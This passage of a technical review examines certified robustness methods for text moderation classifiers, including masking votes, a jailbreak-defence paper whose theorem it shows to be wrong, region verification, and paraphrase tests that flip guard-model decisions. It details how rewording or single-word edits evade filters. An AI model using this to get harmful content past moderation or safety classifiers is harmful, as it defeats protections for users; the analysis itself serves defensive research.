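lead > 2 − 2ρ.

For a message of 50 words of which each copy keeps 5, the condition gives:

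| Words changed | Overlap ρ | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 1.09 |

A lead can't be greater than 1, so no vote can certify seven changes, even if it is unanimous.

This is a problem for moderation when the harm depends on one word, because that word survives in only 10% of the copies. If the rest of the message looks innocent, the base classifier labels about 90% of the copies "acceptable", and the smoothed classifier misses the abuse. The lead of 0.80 also certifies the wrong label against up to four changes.

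Keeping more words does not solve this. If each copy keeps a fraction q of the words, the decisive word appears in a fraction q of the copies, so q must exceed one half for "harmful" to win. Certifying the result against a single change then requires a lead above 2q, which is impossible because 2q is more than 1 and no lead can exceed 1. The operator could instead flag any message if the classifier labels at least 5% of its copies harmful. That would catch the abusive message but would not provide a certificate, because one replacement can remove the decisive word.

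Any certificate that allows arbitrary replacements can cover changes that make a harmless message harmful. "I will meet you tomorrow" and "I will kill you tomorrow" differ by one word, so if a certificate covers all one-word changes to the first sentence, the classifier must give both the same label. Masking is better suited to messages whose harm is spread over many words, such as a long fraudulent email.

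### An incorrect theorem in a jailbreak defence

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply masking to chatbot prompts in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their system keeps the fixed parts of the prompt and a random subset of the user's tokens. A version of the language model Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on such incomplete prompts, refuses or complies with each masked copy, and the system follows the majority of these decisions.

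Under the paper's theorem, a decision is safe when the lead exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives a threshold of 2 − 2ρ before presenting the weaker condition as its result. The weaker condition is false for a three-word prompt where each copy keeps one word, the first two words produce label A, and the third produces label B. A leads by 2/3 to 1/3, a margin of 1/3, and the overlap ρ for one change is 2/3. The stated condition requires a lead above −1/3, so it certifies the prompt, even though replacing one of the A words with a B word reverses the vote. The correct condition requires a lead above 2/3, so it does not certify the prompt.

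The error removes most of the reported guarantees. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, and report that 73.5% of prompts are then certified against five changes. With 70% kept, the overlap for a single change is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4, so no prompt can be certified. None can be certified with 50% kept either. With 10% kept, prompts can be certified against at most six changes under the correct condition, compared with a reported median of 28.

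Some reported radii are too large even for the incorrect condition. With 70% kept, eight changes leave an overlap of at most 0.3⁸, or about 0.000066, so certifying eight changes requires a lead of about 0.99987. At the stated confidence, 100,000 unanimous copies establish a lead of only 0.99986, so the radius could not exceed seven. One table gives a median of eight for this setting, and another gives averages between 14.3 and 15.2.

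The results of actual attacks don't depend on the theorem. The success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a harmful suffix, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence that the fine-tuned model and its vote resist that attack. Even a correct version of the theorem would not cover GCG, because the proof is based on the number of replaced tokens and an added suffix makes the prompt longer.

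### Synonym lists

Many more word changes can be certified if the attacker may use only certain words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows every word in a text to change at once, but only to a listed synonym. Each random copy of the text replaces every word with one of up to 100 related words. Swapping a word for a synonym changes only part of its list of possible replacements. If each of ten words shares at least 95% of its list with those of its synonyms, the total overlap is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and the same condition requires a lead above 0.80. At 90%, the overlap is 0.35, which is too low to certify anything. Ye and colleagues also proved that their bounds on the vote shares cannot be improved without more information about the classifier.

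The lists come from chains of synonyms. When a chain connects fewer than 100 words, they all share one list, so the vote cannot distinguish them. Longer lists therefore make certification easier but obscure differences in meaning. For a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, lists of 20 words gave 88.47% accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%, and with 1,000 words they fell to 67.54% and 65.13%. BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.92%.

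Ye and colleagues concluded that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, a synonym attack, must also be at least 87.35%. But in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) attacked a BERT model trained with SAFER, and its accuracy on IMDB fell from 91.8% to 23.8%. The results can differ because TextFooler chooses replacements from its own source rather than SAFER's lists, and because Moon and colleagues trained their own copy of the model. An attacker trying to evade moderation has no reason to use only synonyms from a published list.

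### Insertions, deletions and reordering

*CERT-ED* (2024) removes the restriction on vocabulary and covers insertions and deletions too. Each copy deletes every word independently with probability p. If an attacker inserts words and the random deletion happens to remove them all, what remains has the same distribution as a copy of the original. Because the copies have no fixed positions, the shift of later words that breaks LipsLev's proof does no harm here. For r edits of any kind, the condition is

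lead > 2 − 2pʳ.

With p = 0.9 and a lead of 0.80, the certificate covers four edits of any kind. The same argument gives five if the attacker can only insert words and fifteen if the attacker can only delete them. The paper's table names the operations in reverse, as edits that turn the altered text back into the original.

An edit here is a change to a whole word, however many characters it affects. Changing "idiot" to "id1ot" counts as one edit, while splitting it into "idi ot" counts as two, a replacement and an insertion.

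The transformer RoBERTa produced these results with 90% of words deleted. The last two columns come from samples of 1,000 texts, and the undefended model is an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

| Test set | Average length in words | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Median certified radius in words | Under TextFooler, undefended | Under TextFooler, with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 91.72% | 3 | 22.10% | 56.10% |
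| IMDB | 231 | 88.26% | 2 | 8.00% | 54.00% |
| Spam emails | 228 | 97.81% | 6 | 36.20% | 95.45% |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 98.28% | 6 | 64.60% | 93.90% |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 93.18% | 5 | 50.70% | 83.50% |

A deletion rate of 90% allows a radius of at most six, and at least half of the spam emails reached that maximum. Deleting 95% of the words raised their median radius to ten without reducing accuracy, while deleting 99% raised it to 25 but cut accuracy to 84.19%. Spam detection is the closest of these tasks to moderation, and the results suggest that the signs of spam are spread through the text. But six edits amount to less than 3% of a 228-word email, and a paraphrase usually changes far more.

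The vote also resisted TextFooler, which can change more words than any of the certified radii cover, much better than the undefended model did. Timeouts may have inflated some of the attack results, though. On SatNews, every attack with the tool Clare ran out of time.

Short messages get much less protection. With p = 0.9, about 35% of the copies of a ten-word message are empty. If the classifier labels an empty text acceptable, "harmful" can lead by at most 0.30, which is enough to certify one edit but not two.

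*Text-CRS* (2023) had earlier certified synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, using a different kind of noise for each. It treats a deletion as replacing the word's embedding with padding and moving the padding to the end, so its proof needs a limit on how far words move in total. *CERT-ED* points out that deleting the first of 50 words moves them by 98 places in total, while that limit can never exceed 50. The published certificate therefore does not cover the deletion of an arbitrary word in any text longer than two words.

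This gap is in the proof and could be closed. For insertions and deletions, *Text-CRS* shuffles the whole text at random, so the result has the same distribution whatever order the words started in. Word order therefore cannot affect the vote, and the limit on movement is unnecessary. With a deletion rate of 0.7, CERT-ED's argument for deletions would then certify one deleted word whenever the lead exceeds 0.30. The proof for insertions is harder to fix because the certified radius for Gaussian noise is smaller than the largest distance between two word embeddings, so it does not cover every word an attacker might insert.

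Full shuffling also discards word order, so the vote cannot distinguish "Tom threatened Ann" from "Ann threatened Tom". It reduced accuracy only slightly on news topics and on product and film reviews, where order matters less than it can in abuse.

For BERT on IMDB, *Text-CRS* reports certified accuracies of 89.6% for substitution, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion at its lowest noise levels. The table gives no radius, but these figures are close to the 91.52% ordinary accuracy of an unsmoothed BERT, so they probably apply to very small radii. In the accompanying curves, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows and drops to zero at a cut-off.

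### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (December 2025) tries to make masked copies more readable. A language model first reduces the message to its most important words. The system masks some of these at random and fills the gaps with synonyms. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG-News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK.

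The proof does not support these radii. CluCERT's condition is lead > 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ is the largest probability that the label changes when a copy keeps a changed word. In the worst case γ is 1, which gives the usual condition. CluCERT instead sets γ to the top label's vote share, assuming that a changed word's presence in a copy is independent of the label. An attacker can choose words that break this assumption. Suppose each copy keeps one of seven words, of which five produce "harmful" and two "acceptable". With γ = 5/7, the condition certifies two changes, but replacing two of the five "harmful" words with words that produce "acceptable" changes the label, with three votes for "harmful" and four for "acceptable".

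The synonym step creates a more basic problem, because the proof requires two copies to be identical whenever the changed word is masked. A synonym lookup starts from the word it replaces, so if an attacker changes "good" to "terrible", the filler might change from "fine" to "awful" and the copies would differ. The grouping step also selects copies based on the text, and the bound on random masks does not account for this. The reported radii are therefore estimates of robustness rather than certificates.

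The four methods certify different things, which makes their headline figures hard to compare:

| Method | Changes covered | Test texts | Certified result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, Ye and colleagues | any number of listed synonyms | IMDB | 87.35% of reviews | 23.8% accuracy, TextFooler |
| *Text-CRS* | substituted synonyms | IMDB | 89.6%, radius not stated | 84.4% on texts that had fooled an undefended model |
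| *CERT-ED* | any insertion, deletion or replacement of words | IMDB | median of two edits | 54.0% accuracy, TextFooler |
| *CluCERT* | any replacement of words | AG-News | average of 3.51 words, not proved | 29.8% of TextBugger attacks succeeded |

The 84.4% is for texts that TextFooler had tuned against a different model, which are easier to withstand than texts tuned against the vote itself.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. *Text-CRS* classifies 100,000 copies per text, *CERT-ED* 5,000 and *CluCERT* 1,000. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, CERT-ED took 2.4 seconds per AG-News text and 5.8 seconds per SatNews text. RanMASK took about three times as long as CERT-ED on average. CluCERT sends its copies to a commercial API, so every certificate also costs money. A team could limit certification to a test sample, but classifying live messages would still require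 the vote, perhaps with fewer copies.

### Smoothing the encoder's output

The certificates above concern a final label, so a team that adds a new category or changes the head has to compute them again. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the encoder's output instead. They add Gaussian noise to the input, scale each resulting embedding to length 1 and take the average. Let m be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the clean embedding, and let S = (1 + m)/2. If the input shifts by at most ε in l2 distance, the cosine similarity between the new averaged embedding and the clean one is at least

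2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ.

The reasoning resembles that for the Gaussian vote. S is the average of a score between 0 and 1, and Gaussian smoothing limits how quickly such an average can fall. For example, if m = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, then S = 0.95 and the similarity is at least 0.79. With the same m and σ, the similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 for shifts up to 0.24.

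Xia and colleagues tested the method on image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, where the certificate covers changes in pixel values. For text, the noise would have to be added to the token embeddings, and the certificate would cover small changes to those vectors, not changes of wording. The bound might also be too loose for moderation. The earlier linear head with a logit of 1.2 needed a cosine similarity above 0.955. To guarantee that similarity under even the smallest shift, the noisy copies would have to average more than 0.955 similarity to the clean embedding before any shift.

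## Certificates for regions of meaning

A certified radius covers every direction around an embedding equally, but rewording a message moves its embedding further in some directions than in others. An analyst can instead generate rewordings, compute their embeddings and draw a region around them. If the classifier flags every point in the region, it will also flag any new wording whose embedding falls inside. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how many new wordings fall inside and whether they should all get the same label.

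### The embedding gap

An encoder turns each text into a pooled embedding, but there is no way to turn an arbitrary vector back into text. Casadio and colleagues use the term embedding gap for the resulting mismatch between regions of embedding space and sets of sentences that share a meaning. A region may therefore consist almost entirely of vectors that match no sentence. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argue in *ANTONIO*, a paper on a software tool for building such regions, that a small ball around a training sentence probably contains no unseen sentence, in which case verifying the ball gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy.

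A region can also contain a sentence with a different meaning, and then the certificate guarantees the wrong label for that sentence. In one of Casadio and colleagues' examples, a user tells a chatbot that they like chatting to a human and asks whether it is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. A region containing both sentences would include two classes.

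### Boxes around reworded sentences

Casadio and colleagues studied two filtering tasks that resemble moderation. One was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, based on 6,800 questions from the R-U-A-Robot dataset. The other was to pick out medical questions from 2,917 queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The encoder Sentence-BERT turned each sentence into 384 numbers, which principal component analysis reduced to the 30 combinations that vary most. A classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units correctly labelled 93.6% of the robot test set and 94.5% of the medical test set. The proofs cover only this classifier, because the encoder is too large for the verifiers used in the study.

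Variants of each sentence in the class of interest were generated by adding typos, by deleting, repeating or reordering words, or by having a language model rewrite the sentence. The region for each sentence is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the sentence and its variants.

Rotating the axes first makes the box tighter. In the earlier example, with "stupid" at (1, 3) and "dumb" at (3, 1), the ordinary box could not be certified. Along the two diagonals, both words have the same first coordinate, 2.83, and differ only in the second, so the rotated box is the line between them and the proof succeeds. In higher dimensions, singular value decomposition finds suitable axes by identifying the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Rotating the classifier's weights in the same way leaves its outputs unchanged, so the proof loses no accuracy.

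They also tried larger regions. They drew one box around the whole class and used an algorithm to shrink it until it excluded every known sentence of the other class. They also sorted the class into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each. The verifier ERAN could certify at most 4.1% of the cluster boxes and failed to certify the single box.

### Verified regions and new wordings

Casadio and colleagues report two percentages for each kind of region. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the verifier proves that the classifier labels every point correctly. Generalisability is the share of newly generated variants whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. The table gives both percentages for a classifier with ordinary training. ε is the distance from the centre of a cube to each face.

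| Regions | Robot questions: verified | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: verified | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no variants, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical task. Larger cubes contain far more variants, but nearly all of these cubes are impossible to verify. The boxes around variants do better on both measures. On the medical task, their average volume is about 200 times that of the larger cubes, yet ERAN verified ten times as many boxes. This is probably because a cube extends equally in every direction, including directions in which rewording barely moves the embedding but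 the classifier's output changes quickly.

Better verifiers and training raised the verified share. Marabou, a verifier that gives exact answers if it has enough time, proved 61.57% of the medical boxes for the same classifier. Casadio and colleagues then trained a classifier on the worst points a gradient search found inside the boxes, which raised Marabou's share to 82.24%. Another verifier, αβ-CROWN, proved 88.41% for that classifier. Just adding the variants to the training data lowered Marabou's share to 38.22%. For robot questions, the best result on boxes around word-level variants was 45.12%.

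The table can make the guarantee look stronger than it is, because the "variants inside" columns count variants in all regions, verified or not. For robot questions, 47.67% of variants fell inside the boxes, but ERAN verified fewer than 2% of those boxes. A moderator would want to know the share of new wordings that fall inside verified boxes.

A later experiment reports that share as 21.65% for robot questions and 70.6% for medical ones. However, these figures probably do not measure performance on new wordings, because the experiment scored 44,013 and 15,530 sentences, exactly the numbers of variants generated from the positive sentences to build the boxes. The share inside is also close to the verified share, at 58.82% against 58.71% for one medical classifier, as one would expect if each verified box mostly contained the variants that define it.

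Even a reliable figure would describe machine-generated variants of known sentences, not the wordings that users invent. A verified box also doesn't help with a live message, because checking whether the message falls inside requires its embedding, and the classifier can label the message directly from that embedding. Casadio and colleagues suggest deploying the verified boxes together with the classifier to catch more dangerous queries, but the classifier already flags everything in a verified box. The boxes are useful before deployment, as evidence of how the classifier will treat messages that nobody has tested.

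### The choice of encoder and the quality of the rewordings

Casadio and colleagues repeated the procedure with two larger encoders, versions of S-GPT with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 22 million for Sentence-BERT. The table shows results for ordinarily trained classifiers, with Marabou as the verifier.

| Encoder | Robot questions: F1 | Robot questions: boxes verified | Medical: F1 | Medical: boxes verified |
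|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, 22M | 93.4% | 2.56% | 94.2% | 58.71% |
| S-GPT, 1.3B | 91.5% | 0.34% | 90.0% | 11.02% |
| S-GPT, 2.7B | 91.8% | 0.35% | 91.2% | 13.44% |

The encoders differ by only a few points in F1 but by a factor of four or more in verified boxes. Training on worst-case points did not close the gap on the medical task, where the best results were 73.47% with Sentence-BERT and 24.92% with S-GPT. On robot questions, that training also lowered F1 from 91.8% to 75.1% for the largest encoder's classifier and by about two points for Sentence-BERT's.

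Casadio and colleagues attribute the difference to the S-GPT boxes, whose volumes are 10⁵² to 10⁵⁵ times larger. In 30 dimensions, that corresponds to sides roughly 55 to 70 times longer. If S-GPT's embeddings use a larger scale, part of this difference in size has no bearing on robustness. Comparing the width of each box with the typical distance between unrelated sentences would show how much of the difference comes from scale.

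The boxes also depend on whether the variants keep the original meaning. The language model Vicuna rewrote the sentences, and two people checked 50 rewrites for each task. They judged that the label still applied to 78% and 70% of the rewritten robot questions, and to 88% and 74% of the medical ones. These percentages are rough because the two annotators often disagreed about which rewrites had changed class. Discarding variants whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less raised the verified share from 15.92% to 21.89% for robot questions. But this filter relies on the same encoder whose similarity scores are in question, so it may also remove valid paraphrases that the encoder handles badly.

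Few verified boxes contained sentences of the wrong class. The highest count was 3, which Casadio and colleagues report as 0.09% of all 3,400 boxes. Only about 744 boxes had passed verification, so the rate among verified boxes was about 0.4%. Those boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 variants generated from sentences of the other class. Some came from questionable labels in the data, and the medical boxes contained no sentences of the wrong class.

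### Boxes around known toxic texts

Kezins and colleagues applied the same idea to toxicity, with a larger region and a simpler proof. Instead of drawing a box around one message and its variants, they drew boxes around the embeddings of 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. The classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a linear head. If coordinate i of the embedding lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest logit in the box is

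min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d·l_d, w_d·u_d) + b.

The lowest logit in the box is the lower end of the range from interval arithmetic, which is exact for a single linear layer. If this logit exceeds ln(τ/(1−τ)), the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates, so it is fast even for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Kezins and colleagues tested a single rotated box for each classifier, then several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. They set two thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 acceptable texts. The balanced threshold gives the best combination of detection and false alarms. The lenient threshold equals the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts, so the classifier catches all of them.

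| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful evaluation texts flagged | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Lenient threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Acceptable evaluation texts flagged at the lenient threshold | 59% | 83% | 3% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Single box | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
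| Several boxes | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
| Gaussian-mixture coverage, balanced threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Gaussian-mixture coverage, lenient threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

Every configuration contained a point that the classifier would label acceptable. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that testing cannot replace verification.

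Each classifier gave at least one of the 10,000 texts a score below both thresholds. The single box contains all 10,000 embeddings by construction, so it had to fail, and looking up the lowest score would have shown this without a proof. Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as confirmation that the counterexamples are real. The scores do confirm that the classifiers miss known harmful texts, but the box was not needed to find this out.

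The cause of failure is less clear for the clusters. The clustering algorithm can exclude outlying texts from every cluster, so the lowest-scoring texts may not be in any box. The published results also give only one outcome per configuration, not the number of boxes that failed.

A box of this kind would probably fail even if the classifier caught every text. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates that contribute equally to the logit. The lowest of 10,000 logits would typically be about 4 standard deviations below the average. But the worst corner of the box combines the lowest contribution from every coordinate, so its logit is about 107 standard deviations below the average. Real embeddings are less uniform, and the corner may be less extreme, but a counterexample there would be weak evidence about real messages. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that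 they cannot convert a counterexample back into text.

The boxes also described harmful text poorly. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box for Llama-3.1-8B from 9,900 of the texts, it contained only 23% of 100 held-out harmful texts. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the held-out harmful texts, but also between 44% and 65% of the acceptable ones, depending on how one reads the paper's definition of precision. To pass verification on that box, GPT-2 would have had to flag all those acceptable texts.

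### Why a tighter shape doesn't help a linear head

The tightest convex region around a set of embeddings is their convex hull, which consists of all their weighted averages. Casadio and colleagues describe it as the ideal shape but too expensive to compute in many dimensions. With a linear head, there is no need to compute it. Let g(x) = w·x + b be the logit, and let the weights λ₁, …, λ_N be non-negative and add up to 1. Then

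g(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N·x_N) = λ₁g(x₁) + … + λ_N·g(x_N).

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the lowest logit in the hull belongs to one of the original examples. The hull therefore passes exactly when every example passes. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts is enough to check this, so no separate proof is needed.

This applies to any convex region that contains all the examples, since it also contains their convex hull. The region fails if any example fails. If all the examples pass, it can fail only at points outside the hull, and the embedding gap makes it hard to tell whether any text corresponds to those points.

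The hull can contain embeddings of untested texts, but it probably contains very few, because the number of examples needed to surround a typical new point grows exponentially with the dimension if the points are normally distributed. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the larger box contained less than a quarter of the held-out harmful texts.

An ordinary statistical bound is more useful for new texts. If all 10,000 examples had passed, one could be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 3 in 10,000 texts from the same source. The examples would have to be a random sample that was not used to train the classifier or set its threshold.

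If the head has hidden layers, however, two points can get the same label while a point between them gets a different one. For example, with one input x, the logit ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 equals |x| − 1. It is 1 at both x = −2 and x = 2 but −1 at x = 0, so testing only the two ends would miss the failure. The classifiers that Casadio and colleagues verified have a hidden layer, so a proof over one of their boxes can establish that the points between the variants also get the right label, which testing the variants does not.

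### What the mixture percentages assume

Kezins and colleagues also modelled the harmful embeddings as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped clouds. Cloud k has weight π_k, centre μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k, which describes its spread in each direction. A linear head turns each cloud into a normal distribution of logits with mean m_k = w·μ_k + b and variance s_k² = wᵀΣ_k·w. With t = ln(τ/(1−τ)), the share of the modelled distribution that the classifier flags is

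π₁Φ((m₁ − t)/s₁) + … + π_K·Φ((m_K − t)/s_K).

This formula is exact for the mixture, but the coverage figures of 55%, 90% and 80% apply to harmful texts only if their embeddings follow that mixture. The calculation does not account for a poor fit.

For BERT, the model has a single cloud with a full covariance matrix, so m₁ is the average of the 10,000 logits and s₁² is their variance. The method therefore amounts to fitting a normal curve to the scores. The two BERT percentages imply an average logit close to 0, or a score of about 0.5. Coverage is so sensitive to the threshold because the centre of the curve lies almost exactly at the balanced threshold of 0.48. The 100% coverage at the lenient threshold of 0.13 cannot be literally true of the 10,000 texts, because at least one scored only 0.070.

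The mixture figures also conflict with direct counts. BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful evaluation texts, but the mixture predicts 55%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of 100 harmful scores was 0.80, yet the mixture puts 20% of harmful texts below that score. If both samples came from the same population and the mixture were right, the chance of finding no scores below 0.80 among 100 texts would be about 2 in 10 billion. Either the samples differ or the mixture fits badly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a bad fit could result from using diagonal covariance matrices, which ignore all correlations between coordinates. The paper does not report how many of the 10,000 texts score above each threshold, which would have given the coverage of the sample without any model.

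The evaluation results imply that GPT-2 flags 83 of the 100 acceptable texts at the lenient threshold, so its higher coverage of 98% comes from flagging nearly everything.

Even an accurate coverage figure would apply to harmful texts drawn at random, while an attacker can choose which texts to send and try again after a failure. With 90% coverage, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get at least one message through about 65% of the time.

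### Certificates for a declared list of paraphrases

Another approach is to certify a specific list of rewordings instead of a continuous region. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) does this for document search, with calculations checked in the proof checker Lean. The certificate lists a query's paraphrases and records R, the largest distance between the query's embedding and that of any paraphrase. A document's score is the dot product of its embedding and the query's. If the document's embedding has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that replacing the query with a listed paraphrase changes the score by at most R.

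With a linear moderation head, a message keeps its label under every paraphrase on the list if its certified radius exceeds R. But an operator who can embed the whole list can also classify every paraphrase on it, which gives the exact answer. The bound is more useful when an operator plans to train several heads on the same encoder, because R depends only on the encoder and the list.

The certificate covers a paraphrase missing from the list only if its embedding lies within R of the original, and once someone has computed that embedding, the classifier can label the paraphrase directly. Koomullil also notes that extending the list never decreases R. A developer who leaves out difficult paraphrases therefore gets a more impressive certificate, so auditors need to check how the developer chose the list. Lean does not check whether the listed texts preserve the meaning; this is a stated assumption.

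Koomullil tested whether the embeddings of paraphrases are closer to the original's than those of edits that change its meaning. For each of 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 edits that changed the meaning, such as negations. Three other language models checked them. With text-embedding-3-large, the encoder that LionGuard 2 uses, every paraphrase was closer to the original than every meaning-changing edit for only 29.7% of questions. With an open encoder, this was true for 19.6%. For the remaining questions, any ball around the original that contained all the paraphrases would also contain at least one edit that changed the meaning.

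The short edits often changed only one or two words, while the paraphrases restructured the whole question. Encoders respond strongly to surface form. On long paragraphs, the separation held in 98% to 100% of cases. Many abusive messages are short, so the result for questions is probably more relevant to moderation, although Koomullil did not test harmful text.

A list can support a broader claim if its entries are random draws from a known source. Suppose a paraphrase generator produces 25 independent rewordings of a message and the classifier flags them all. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 11.3% of that generator's rewordings of the message would escape detection. This bound does not apply to rewordings by human users or a different model.

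### Certificates for random changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, prove bounds for changes that occur at random. They add a random number between −c and c, independently, to each of a module's n inputs. Let γ be the module's Lipschitz constant, and let C be a limit on how far the noise shifts the average output. With probability at least 1 − φ, the output for each of m chosen texts then changes by at most

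C + cγ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ)).

Random changes may push the output in one direction on average. The main novelty in Zhou and colleagues' work is subtracting a constant, C, from the output to reduce this effect.

If γ refers to l2 distance, however, this bound is weaker than the ordinary Lipschitz bound. The noise cannot move the input by more than c√n, so the output never changes by more than cγ√n for any text. The square root in the probabilistic bound is at least 1.17 times √n, even before adding C. With m = 100 and φ = 0.01, it is 4.45 times √n.

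A second bound is more useful because it needs no Lipschitz constant, which standard attention lacks. If V is an upper limit on the variance of the change in output, the bound is

C + √(V·m/φ).

For a single message and φ = 0.05, this bound equals C plus about 4.5 standard deviations. Suppose random typos shift a message's logit by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The bound is then 1.54, so a harmful message with a logit of 2 would stay above a probability threshold of 0.5 for at least 95% of such typos. The average and variance usually have to be estimated from samples, and a full certificate would need to allow for errors in those estimates.

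Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They changed the formatting of prompts and added keyboard typos, invisible or lookalike characters and markup, but did not test paraphrases. The second bound could cover paraphrases from a fixed generator, since it does not depend on the form of the noise. The guarantee would then hold for that generator's output as a whole, but an attacker who can query the classifier would search for the few wordings that escape detection.

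## Tests with paraphrases: how moderation models behave without a proof

A paraphrase test gives a classifier a message and several rewordings of it, then counts how often the decision flips. The tester needs only the classifier's answers, so the method works on commercial services and on guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. Published flip rates range from 0% to 100%. This spread comes partly from differences between the models, but the studies also count different things and vary in how carefully they check that the rewordings keep the original meaning.

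### Rewritten comments and four commercial services

Achara and Chhabra tested four moderation services on four groups of comments from the Jigsaw toxicity collection and on 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They either translated one sentence of each comment into German and back or asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the comment. The table shows the lowest and highest change in the share of flagged comments across the five groups, in percentage points.

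| Service | Back-translation | Rewriting by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.7 to 5.7 | 20.1 to 31.8 |
| Perspective | 1.3 to 2.6 | 7.3 to 14.4 |
| Google Cloud | 2.8 to 6.4 | 8.8 to 17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7 to 2.9 | 5.4 to 12.8 |

These are net changes, so a comment newly rated acceptable cancels out one newly rated harmful. They also include comments that no service had flagged originally. Someone trying to evade a filter cares about the flagged comments, and the effect on those was much larger. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the Reddit comments, OpenAI's service stopped flagging 65% of those it had flagged before, although the overall share of flagged comments fell by only 20 points. Perspective and Clarifai also stopped flagging more than half of the comments they had flagged.

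Some of these releases were correct, since rewriting removed the harm from 16 of the 100 harmful Reddit comments in the manual check described earlier. If the same proportion applies to the flagged comments, and OpenAI's service released every comment that had become harmless, it also released about half of the flagged comments while they were still harmful.

Language models often soften abusive text without being asked. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions and told it only to paraphrase them. Ten language experts then rated the originals and paraphrases on a four-step scale from formal to taboo, without knowing which was which. Paraphrasing lowered derogatory sentences by 0.87 steps on average and taboo ones by 1.7. If a classifier changes its label after such a paraphrase, the new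 label may be correct, but not always, because a polite sentence can still demean a group. Someone therefore has to judge whether each paraphrase is still harmful before counting a changed label as an error. Users who want to keep the insult may also reword messages quite differently from GPT-4o-mini.

### Guard models and sets of paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models that score a chatbot's responses from 0 to 1, where 1 means safe. The prompts came from ToxiGen, and the language model Qwen 1.5 4B generated both the responses and their paraphrases. Qwen then checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning.

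A response counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label. The table groups responses by their original score as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or more).

| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
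| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column matters most for evasion but is probably the least precise. Percentages such as 75.0 and 60.0 suggest that some of these groups contained very few responses.

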